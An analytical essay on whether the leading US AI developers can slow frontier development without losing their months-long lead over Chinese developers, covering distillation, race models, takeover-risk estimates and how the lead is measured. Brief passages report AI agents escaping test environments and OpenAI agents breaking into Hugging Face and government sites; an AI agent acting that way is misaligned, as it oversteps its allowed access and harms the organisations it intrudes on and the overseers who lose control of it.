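# Cheap copying, short leads, and whether a frontier AI developer can afford to slow down

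## The case against slowing down, and the reply

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are American. Other developers in the United States and China trail them by months. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models, as did Elon Musk of xAI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, links those calls to a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped their test environments, and to the fear that AI that helps build its own successors could advance too quickly for people to control.

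The case against a leading developer slowing down is that the developers behind it would keep advancing and overtake it. The reply is that those developers advance largely by learning from the leader, so they would slow down too.

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable model at a given time, and a follower is one whose best model trails it. In most of the public argument, the leader is the United States and the follower is China's developers taken together, though the same reasoning applies to a single company with a rival behind it. The lead is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has today, so a follower whose model matches what the leader had seven months ago is seven months behind. Catch-up time is how many months the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two numbers are equal only if the follower makes that progress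 as fast as the leader did, and much of the dispute is about whether it can.

Worry about followers grew in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. It claimed to have trained the model for 6 million dollars, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the chips for this work, lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in a day. In its account of the episode, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, says China had only half caught up, because nearly two years later its best models are still about six months behind.

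### Reasoning models, and how others learn from them

The models at issue are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer.

Developers can teach this skill in two ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, such as a hard maths problem, and receives a reward when it succeeds. Nobody shows it a solution, so it has to find one by trial and error over many attempts. American firms now devote more than half their computing resources to RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times.

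Distillation lets a developer skip the search by training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and, where they are visible, the steps that led to them. The Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. DeepSeek was copying its own work, which is ordinary practice. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains on a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

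None of this requires possessing the stronger model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the company's computers, and the output comes back. The customer never holds the model but can save its outputs. Both companies now hide their models' full reasoning from customers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that this offers limited protection, because a programmer who uses Anthropic's model Claude through the API still sees the code it writes and most of the actions it takes.

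Most of China's leading developers release their best models with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and when they are open, anyone can download them and run the model with enough computing power. After releasing the weights, the developer can't take the model back or control what users do with it.

### Why a short lead seems to rule out caution

Written out as premises, the case against slowing runs as follows.

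1. Followers can copy a leading model's abilities cheaply and within months.
2. The leader's lead is therefore short.
3. Each month that the leader spends on safety testing or a pause is a month of lead lost.
4. So slowing down hands the lead to developers who may be less careful.

There is good evidence of large-scale copying. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. *The Imitation Trap*, AI Under Heaven's essay on China's AI companies, estimates that Chinese equivalents usually follow an American launch after roughly four to six months. The lead is also short because China has a great many of the world's best AI researchers, but a short lead is enough for this argument, whatever its cause.

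David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", warned in June that overregulation could cost the United States its advantage (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying the country is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If China pulled ahead, he added, "then nothing else matters". President Trump has said much the same ("whoever wins AI wins"), as Kumari (2026) recounts in *AI slow down*. House Speaker Mike Johnson has ruled out a moratorium for the same reason.

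Both Sacks and Bessent have since told the companies to slow themselves down if they are so worried. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports that Sacks challenged the idea that AI companies need government approval to slow down. Bessent made a similar point to Axios, according to El Balad's *US Treasury Secretary: Warnings of AI Risks Exaggerated and Unhelpful* (original in Arabic), while insisting that the Chinese must not overtake the United States. Both men may only have been calling a bluff. Taken at face value, though, their remarks mean that they object only to slowdowns imposed by a government. That is hard to reconcile with "every month counts", because a month's delay loses the same amount of lead whoever orders it.

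Amodei takes the other side of the policy question but accepts a version of premise 3. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that the leading companies must improve their models more slowly. But it sets a limit, in a sentence that Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, takes as a starting point: "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have". If the companies slow down by more than that, Amodei writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He would like "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If the lead is Sacks's six to nine months, and followers keep their speed, American companies can't gain that much time by themselves. This is one reason Amodei also wants an agreement that extends beyond the democracies.

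Qian has a different objection to treating the lead as a budget for slowing down, which is that nobody will say how big it must be. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead before any slowdown how much larger it needed to be, and none had a clear answer. Without one, people can use "get ahead first" to object to slowing down no matter how large the lead is.

That leaves premise 4's claim that the follower may be less careful. Anthropic has argued that Chinese companies release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, and Bessent told Axios he feared that models with 80% or 90% of American capability and no safeguards could turn up anywhere in the world. But the leader's own record in 2026 is poor. Parrack lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at government sites in two countries, and notes that OpenAI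 has warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. Many who make the argument, though, mainly fear that an authoritarian government will hold the most powerful technology, however carefully it was built.

### The reply: a follower that copies must slow down too

Defenders of slowing down can accept that followers copy the leader. But if copying is what keeps followers close, a leader that slows down gives them less to copy, so they slow down too. Premise 3, that each month of caution shortens the lead by a month, is then false or at least exaggerated.

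Some arithmetic shows where the sides part. Suppose the leader works at half its normal speed for a year, and so makes six months' worth of normal progress. A follower that carries on at the leader's normal speed makes twelve months' worth, and the lead shrinks by six. If the follower drops to three quarters of that speed, the leader loses only three months, and if it drops to half, the leader loses nothing. In general:

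lead lost = T × (f − s)

Here T is the length of the slowdown in months, and s and f are the speeds of the leader and the follower during it, each as a fraction of the leader's normal speed. The result is in months of normal progress. In the case against slowing down, f stays at 1 even when s falls, whereas in the reply f falls when s does.

Bessent's remark doesn't answer this point, which concerns what China's developers would be able to do with fewer new American models to learn from. He is surely right that they would not choose to pause because American developers did. But a week after saying so, he told a House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. *America First*, an online essay, points out the tension between these two arguments,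 which sometimes come from the same people. It asks whether, if Chinese progress is "indexed to US progress", slowing American models alone might slow progress everywhere, without a treaty. Leaving this as a question seems right, since Chinese developers could copy a good deal and still make fast progress on their own.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, makes a broader version of the factual premise in *why america wins*. It says that copying happens in every direction, between OpenAI and Anthropic as well as between America and China, and that this is why the big companies are all "within a year or so of each other". Rivals do most of this copying without spies, by talking to each other's models, reading each other's papers and hiring each other's staff. Spillover is all the progress that a follower owes to the leader, whether through these routes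 or through theft. It explains why the companies stay close together, but not how fast the others would move if the leader slowed down.

A December 2026 ChinaTalk article concluded that the United States could slow down and still keep its lead more easily than many assume. The article describes Chinese developers as "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to meet less wind and keep the same pace with less effort. Distillation is one form of drafting. Waiting also lets a follower buy training data more cheaply and adopt methods that someone else has already paid to test. The article puts China six or seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months without drafting. It also predicts that limits on American developers' computing power or methods would erase "a chunk of the US lead", though probably not all of it.

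Part of that disadvantage comes from the backlog of work left to copy. A follower seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's existing work to learn from, so it could keep closing the gap for some time after the leader slowed. But it could not overtake the leader by copying alone. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never passes it.

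Some Chinese executives see their own position this way. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other firms' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that distillation can keep closing the gap, but that it will be "difficult to truly surpass" anyone with it. Zhang also acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, as we would expect if the reply is right. This is weak evidence, because it is a paraphrase of one executive who may have had other motives. AI Under Heaven notes a report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The same essay says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and followers that can do such research would not stop advancing if the Americans did.

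Two further answers to premise 3 don't depend on copying. Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI, and could match China's research speed with a fraction of it. He adds that haste also causes delays, and that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, argues that the disadvantage from safety measures is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That judgement was about the safety rules under discussion at the time, and it applies poorly to the deliberate slowdown Amodei now proposes.

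### What "slowing down" can mean

People in this dispute often argue about different ways of slowing down. A release delay holds a finished model back from outside users while development continues. The leader's best model keeps improving inside the company, and the follower has to wait for new outputs to learn from. For that reason, ChinaTalk distinguishes release delays from pacing, and it describes American regulation as heading towards such delays.

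Slowing development means making the leader's best models improve more slowly, including models that only its staff use. A government or a company might do this by capping the computing power for research or by limiting the use of AI to automate it. Parrack defines pacing in this sense, as running research "below its maximum speed" while still putting models to use.

During a pause, the leader's best model stops improving. Bessent was rejecting a pause, but Amodei had not asked for one. He wrote a few days later that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the formula above, a pause sets the leader's speed s to zero, and slowing development sets it between zero and one. A release delay leaves s at one but can still reduce f.

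### What would settle it

Whether a leader can slow down without losing its lead depends first on how long that lead is. If followers don't slow at all, the lead is the most time the leader can give up before they draw level. Sacks's figure of six to nine months and the three to six months reported by the Hindustan Times differ enough to change the answer. The next question is how much of the followers' progress is copied, and by what routes. Copying through an API depends on the leader's newest models in a way that hiring its former staff does not.

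The follower's unaided speed is how fast it would advance with no spillover, as a fraction of the leader's normal speed. This sets a floor under f. At 0.9, the case against slowing keeps nearly all its force, and at 0.3 it loses most of that force. The answer also depends on what the leader slows, because a release delay and a pause have very different effects on both speeds.

If OpenAI or Anthropic slowed down alone, the other would probably be the nearest follower and the first to gain. Each has far more computing power than any Chinese developer and much less need to copy. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, described a race between the two companies, and the remarks Axios quotes do not mention China.

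## What a lead buys in safety

A developer with a long lead can spend months testing a model, or choose a slower and safer design, and still finish first. With a short lead, it may have to choose between taking these precautions and finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how this pressure affects even a leader that badly wants to avoid a disaster.

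### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI. Each also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

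A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which is roughly true of AI developers who can test each other's released models. The leader has a capability of 2.0 and the follower has 1.7, so the lead is 0.3, and enmity is 0.6.

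If the leader chooses complete safety, its score is 1.0. The follower can beat that by dropping its own safety to just under 0.7, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.7. If it holds back, the leader succeeds for certain and the follower gets only 0.4, so the follower lowers its safety and wins.

The leader can prevent this only by being less safe. Suppose it lowers its safety to 0.5, for a score of 1.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Holding back is also worth 0.2, because the leader succeeds half the time and each success is worth 0.4 to the follower. The follower no longer gains by cutting its safety, but the leader wins with a 50% chance of disaster.

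In general, writing Δ for the lead, the follower gains by undercutting whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e). The highest safety level the leader can afford is therefore:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety when e = 0.3 | when e = 0.6 | when e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, up to a maximum of 1, and halving enmity has the same effect. A leader with a short lead could therefore also increase its safety by making the follower less afraid of its victory. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

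They also found that the race is safer when teams know less about capabilities, because teams take the largest risks when they know they are close rivals. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% when both teams know both capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) complicate that result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. They conclude that a race is usually safer when all states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, where a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. The race in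 *Racing to the Precipice* is fully decisive, since the highest score always wins.

### A follower that may get lucky

In the worked example the follower never wins, but it can in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), published by GovAI. The model has two competing states and three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up one level, so a lucky follower can catch up with the leader or pass it.

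Each state also decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning, but is more likely to cause a disaster than a weaker version the state understands better. The technology is safe and always works at the top level of knowledge, which gives both states a reason to wait.

Whether a lead makes this race safer depends on enmity and on how well the follower's less advanced technology works. If both are low enough, neither state deploys anything until it is safe. If they are somewhat higher, the follower holds off deploying while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up. In that case a lead makes the race safer, as it did for the two teams.

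But if both are high, the follower gambles on its immature technology because it sees little other chance of winning. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. In that case a tie is safer than a gap, because a follower that has caught up can compete with a version it understands better. A wider gap helps only if it is wide enough to make the follower give up.

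This complicates the usual case for protecting a lead. Making copying harder could leave a follower too weak to worry about, or one that is capable, behind and desperate. It is hard to say which applies to China's developers. The model is about military technologies with one decisive winner, and a company selling a second-best chatbot isn't desperate in that sense.

Stafford and colleagues also warn that a small improvement in safety can backfire. In one of their examples, both states always deploy their most powerful version when the chance that an attempt causes a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, a state that is ahead does not deploy at all. A state that used its lead to cut the risk from 21% to 16% could make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then deploy sooner and more recklessly.

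### When the follower should pause first

In the two-team example, the follower also has a reason to pause first, although nearly all the public argument is about whether the leader should. The follower loses the race anyway, and by staying close it forces the leader down to a safety level of 0.5, which leaves the follower with an expected payoff of 0.2. If the follower dropped out, the leader could choose complete safety. The follower's expected payoff would then rise to 0.4, and the leader's would rise from 0.5 to 1.

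A follower's promise to pause works only if the follower has no realistic chance of winning, prefers the leader's victory to a disaster, and would gain little from a second-best system. The leader also has to believe the promise. Once the leader has adopted complete safety, the follower could resume and win with a payoff of about 0.7, which is better than anything it gets by keeping its word. The leader therefore needs to be able to detect a restart early enough to respond, and it must expect the extra time to reduce the risk. If there are several followers, all of them have to pause.

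China's developers fit these conditions badly at present. They are only months behind, close enough to hope for a lucky breakthrough, and they can sell models that are slightly worse than the best. They would fit the conditions better if the gap became very large. But a leader that raced ahead to create such a gap would be taking the risks that the pause was supposed to avoid, and the follower might still not stop.

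### What the models assume about copying

Neither race model includes copying, so in both of them a leader that waits does nothing to slow the follower. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability "independently and uniformly" from the same range, so the follower's capability is the same whatever the leader does. In the GovAI model, a state's chance of learning something new doesn't depend on whether its rival is ahead or behind.

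Both models keep the follower's speed (f in the earlier formula for lead lost) fixed when the leader's speed (s) falls, which is also what the case against slowing down assumes. They can show why a developer with a short lead gives up more by being cautious, but they aren't evidence against the reply that a follower that copies the leader would slow down too. Testing that reply requires a model in which the follower's progress depends on the leader's.

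In Stafford and Trager's model (*The IAEA Solution*, 2022), knowledge passes between rivals by agreement. The follower promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such an agreement can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is moderate. Companies facing unauthorised distillation lack the control that the leader in this model has over what it shares.

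In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition in AI has no finish line and need not have a single winner. They add that a leader that speeds up may also speed up its rivals, because knowledge leaks. One of their examples is OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

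If they are right, losing the lead for a while does much less harm than losing a race, so there is less pressure to skimp on safety. They recognise one possible exception: AI that improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes permanent. They doubt this will happen because it requires returns that keep growing exponentially, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit that growth. But fear of self-improving AI is a large part of why people want to slow down, and someone who takes that fear seriously can't also assume that every lead is temporary.

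### What a lead might be worth

The safety levels in these models don't translate into months of lead. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of lead removes, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the disaster has never happened. Some people who work on the problem have offered numbers, but these are judgements from people who already think the risk is high.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how much time for safety work different levels of political support might provide. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years. Action by the US government could secure one to three years, and a company relying on its own lead would have two to nine months.

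Ryan Greenblatt has elsewhere put the chance of an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems illegitimately take most power and resources from people, at around 40%. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and used it to build more carefully, he would put the chance at perhaps 20%. He thinks a well-used lead of two or three years would make the risk substantially lower still, but he gives no number for that case and doesn't expect it to happen.

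The 20-percentage-point difference between the two estimates can't be attributed to the three-month lead alone. The 40% covers all the ways AI development might go, including ones in which the leading company cares little about safety. The 20% assumes that a particular company leads and has some willingness to use the time.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project imagines that getting from AI that can do all of a company's coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work would take 18 months at full speed. It puts the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75% at that pace, and at around 40% under American regulation alone, with the United States staying ahead of China. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example".

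Under the regime the group envisions, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company was running, and the government would cap it. The cap would average roughly 1% a month for three leading companies. The group admits that this is enormous, and points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

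The same post says that domestic slowing can gain "at most a year or so". Dividing 35 percentage points by 12 months gives about three points less takeover risk for each month of slowing. This figure is useful when someone says that every month of lead counts, because a month spent on safety would count too. But it is very rough, even as a summary of the group's own opinion, because some of the reduction would come from what the assessors made companies do, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, and would not need much extra time.

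Some months would also be worth more than others. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in AI development, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. If so, a leader could waste its lead by using it too early. The group is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether slowing should begin now. Waiting is also risky, because people may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones.

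### How large a lead is enough

Nobody gave Qian a clear answer to this question, but she thinks American policy has an unspoken one, "the larger, the better". The people she spoke to wanted to widen the lead first, through tighter export controls and measures against distillation.

Qian doubts that better measurement would help. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win. They point to its engineers, its data or its electricity supply. Qian argues that these matter little during a slowdown because, for example, abundant electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. If people keep finding another Chinese advantage to worry about, they will never consider a lead long enough to allow a slowdown.

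In the two-team model, a lead is enough when the lead, Δ, equals the enmity, e, and a larger lead adds no further safety. We can't convert enmity into months, so the model doesn't give a number for the real dispute. It suggests, though, that someone who always wants a larger lead wants it for something besides safety, such as military or commercial advantage. Those may be good reasons to want a larger lead, but they aren't reasons to wait for one before slowing down.

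Outside the model, whether a lead is long enough depends on what it is needed for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project would like the development of superintelligence spread over "maybe a decade or so", about as long as the ten years in Greenblatt's most ambitious plan. No American lead is close to that long, and both plans depend on international agreement to get the time. If a leader should slow down only when it can do so for as long as safety might require, no plausible lead is enough.

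A more sensible test is whether the lead is long enough to make slowing down worthwhile. The AI Futures Project has the best answer to Qian's question. It puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because it would have less to copy. The group thinks a year is enough to reduce the risk substantially if the United States uses the time wisely.

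Its proposal also sets no fixed threshold. The United States would slow down by as much as its present lead allows, slow further if China introduced similar regulation, and speed up again if China were about to take the lead. This framing of the decision seems right to me, but the plan would be hard to carry out. The United States would have to notice China's progress in time, including models that Chinese developers had not released, and speed up again before the lead was gone. The estimate of a year is also a judgement, and if China needed only four months, there would be much less room for error.

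## How to measure the lead

The American lead here means how far the United States is ahead of China's developers taken together. Every figure for that lead in months starts as a difference in test scores, so it depends on which tests someone chose and how they converted the difference into time.

### From points to months

Many of these estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many separate tests. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Epoch assigns each model one number, its capability, and each test two numbers, a difficulty and a slope:

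expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. A test's slope sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all its results. Models can be placed on the same scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests, and unlike a percentage, the scale has no upper limit.

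If the American frontier rises by 15 points a year, roughly its pace since 2024, it gains 1.25 points a month. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 145.3. At that rate, the 8.7-point gap would be a lead of about seven months.

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and looks up when an American model first reached it, rather than dividing by an average rate. OpenAI's o3 passed Qwen3-Max's score of 145.3 points on 16 April 2025, so by this method Qwen3-Max was eight months behind in mid-December. The two methods give different answers because progress comes in jumps, whenever a company releases a model.

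Neither answer is precise. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a width equal to nearly eleven months of progress at 15 points a year. The answers also depend on the assumed rate. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year, and at that rate 8.7 points is about four months.

### Lead and catch-up time

Both calculations measure the lead, which depends on how fast the leader covered the ground between the two models. Catch-up time depends on how fast the follower will cover it:

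lead = gap in points / leader's past speed

catch-up time = gap in points / follower's future speed

A follower that gains 15 points a year needs seven months to make up 8.7 points. At 10 points a year it needs more than ten months, and at 20 just over five. This catch-up time is how long the leader would stay ahead if it stopped today, however quickly it had built its lead. A leader that wants to know how long it can wait therefore needs to know the catch-up time.

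The trend in Chinese models' past scores shows how fast their developers advanced while American companies kept releasing models they could learn from. A pause would end those releases, and the supply of chips could also change, so the trend can't show how fast Chinese developers would advance during one.

People often use one number both for how far behind a developer is and for how long it will take to reach the leader's current level. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. It then predicts that China will have today's American capabilities in about six months. That follows only if China advances as fast over the next six months as the United States did over the last six.

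Forecasts of catch-up time also depend on the date they are counted from. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161. Extending the trend for the best Chinese models, scaling01 forecast that China would reach 161 in March 2027. The trend for the Chinese company Moonshot alone gave 23 December 2026. scaling01 counts from the April launch and so reports these forecasts as 11 and 8.6 months. But an American government deciding in mid-July whether to stop would have had less than eight months on the first forecast and just over five on the second. Both forecasts also assume that American releases continue.

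### What the main estimates compare

According to Epoch's best-known figure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Some of that variation comes from the method, because the measured lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then drops. A measurement taken just after a big Chinese launch will therefore be lower than average.

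Separately, Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average, with a gap of eight points. At 15 points a year, eight points would take more than six months to gain. The frontier must have gained them in about four months, through faster progress or a couple of large releases.

Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so people often use the open-weight gap to estimate the gap between the United States and China. This overstates the American lead when China's best model is closed, and understates it when the best open-weight model comes from outside China.

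The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs its own tests on models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute used two kinds of test to find the earlier closed model that each open model most resembled.

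On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

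The institute warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these results. It also says the results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, estimated a longer lag. In May 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 on nine tests in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. UK AISI had found the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had been behind the frontier in cyber even when new. The same model can therefore be five months behind or more than seven, depending on the test.

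### From Kimi K3 to December 2026

In July 2026 many people concluded that the lead was gone after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came first in a test of building web pages, ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says the release "reset the AI race overnight". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

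Broader tests didn't support this. Using early results, scaling01 gave Kimi K3 an ECI score of about 155.5. The American models scoring just below and just above it were 5.3 and 4.4 months older. Comparing the two countries' trendlines gave a lag of 6.1 months. But when scaling01 repeated the exercise with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, the lag was only about a month and a half. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up more than half of that index's weight.

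Chinese models seemed to keep gaining into the autumn. On 5 October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence reported that they trailed American ones by 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. Converting the 3% gap into months requires knowing how fast LiveBench scores rise, and gaps on a test with a maximum score shrink as all models approach that maximum.

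By late November, however, reports suggested a longer lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that put open-weight models three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware projects that the gap could now reach nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made distillation harder.

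| Reading | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, nine tests | about 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
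| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch, cited by Tom's Hardware in November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

The later figures are higher than those from the first half of 2026, apart from CAISI's, so the gap has probably widened by a month or two since the summer. The evidence is weak because the rows compare different things, and Kimi K3's score dates from the week of its launch, when the measured lag was at its lowest.

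### Which way the errors run

Dating models by their release makes the lead look shorter than it is, because American companies use their best models internally before selling them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its launch, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the same version. Fable 5, which scores about the same, came out on 9 June, and scaling01 thinks it is a smaller model distilled from Mythos. If a Chinese model matched them on 23 December, the date that Moonshot's trend suggested, the lead would be ten months measured from Anthropic's internal use in February, eight and a half from the launch of Mythos Preview in April, and six and a half from the release of Fable 5 in June.

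In December, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to match Mythos, which was then eight months old. If that is right, the lead measured from Mythos's launch is at least eight months, though the same article puts the average across tests at six and a half.

The error would cancel out if Chinese developers held their models back for equally long. ChinaTalk cites evidence that they tend to rush them out instead, and adds about two months to the American lead, which is a personal estimate. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk that people would use it for hacking. Dating that model by the release of its weights would overstate the lead.

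An unreleased American model that is far better than anything China has doesn't change the lead, which depends on when the United States passed China's present level. But it lengthens the catch-up time, because China has further to go.

Training aimed at the tests probably makes the lead look shorter too. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many AI companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. American companies do this as well, so part of the effect cancels out, but a follower has more to gain because the leader's published scores show where the follower is behind. Interconnects expects GLM-5.3 to be good at a narrower range of things than its best American rivals. CAISI included two tests whose questions developers could not have trained on, and its estimate of eight months is the longest lag measured since the start of 2026. That is consistent with test-focused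 training making the lead look shorter, but CAISI's other tests also differ from Epoch's, which could also explain the longer estimate.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. The list included no hacking tests and no serious mathematics. When Epoch tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

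The measured lead can vary with the field tested. Coding, where Kimi K3 did best, makes the general lead look too short. Hacking can make it look too long, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test, with 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the American models took full control about 20 times on average and Kimi K3 never did.

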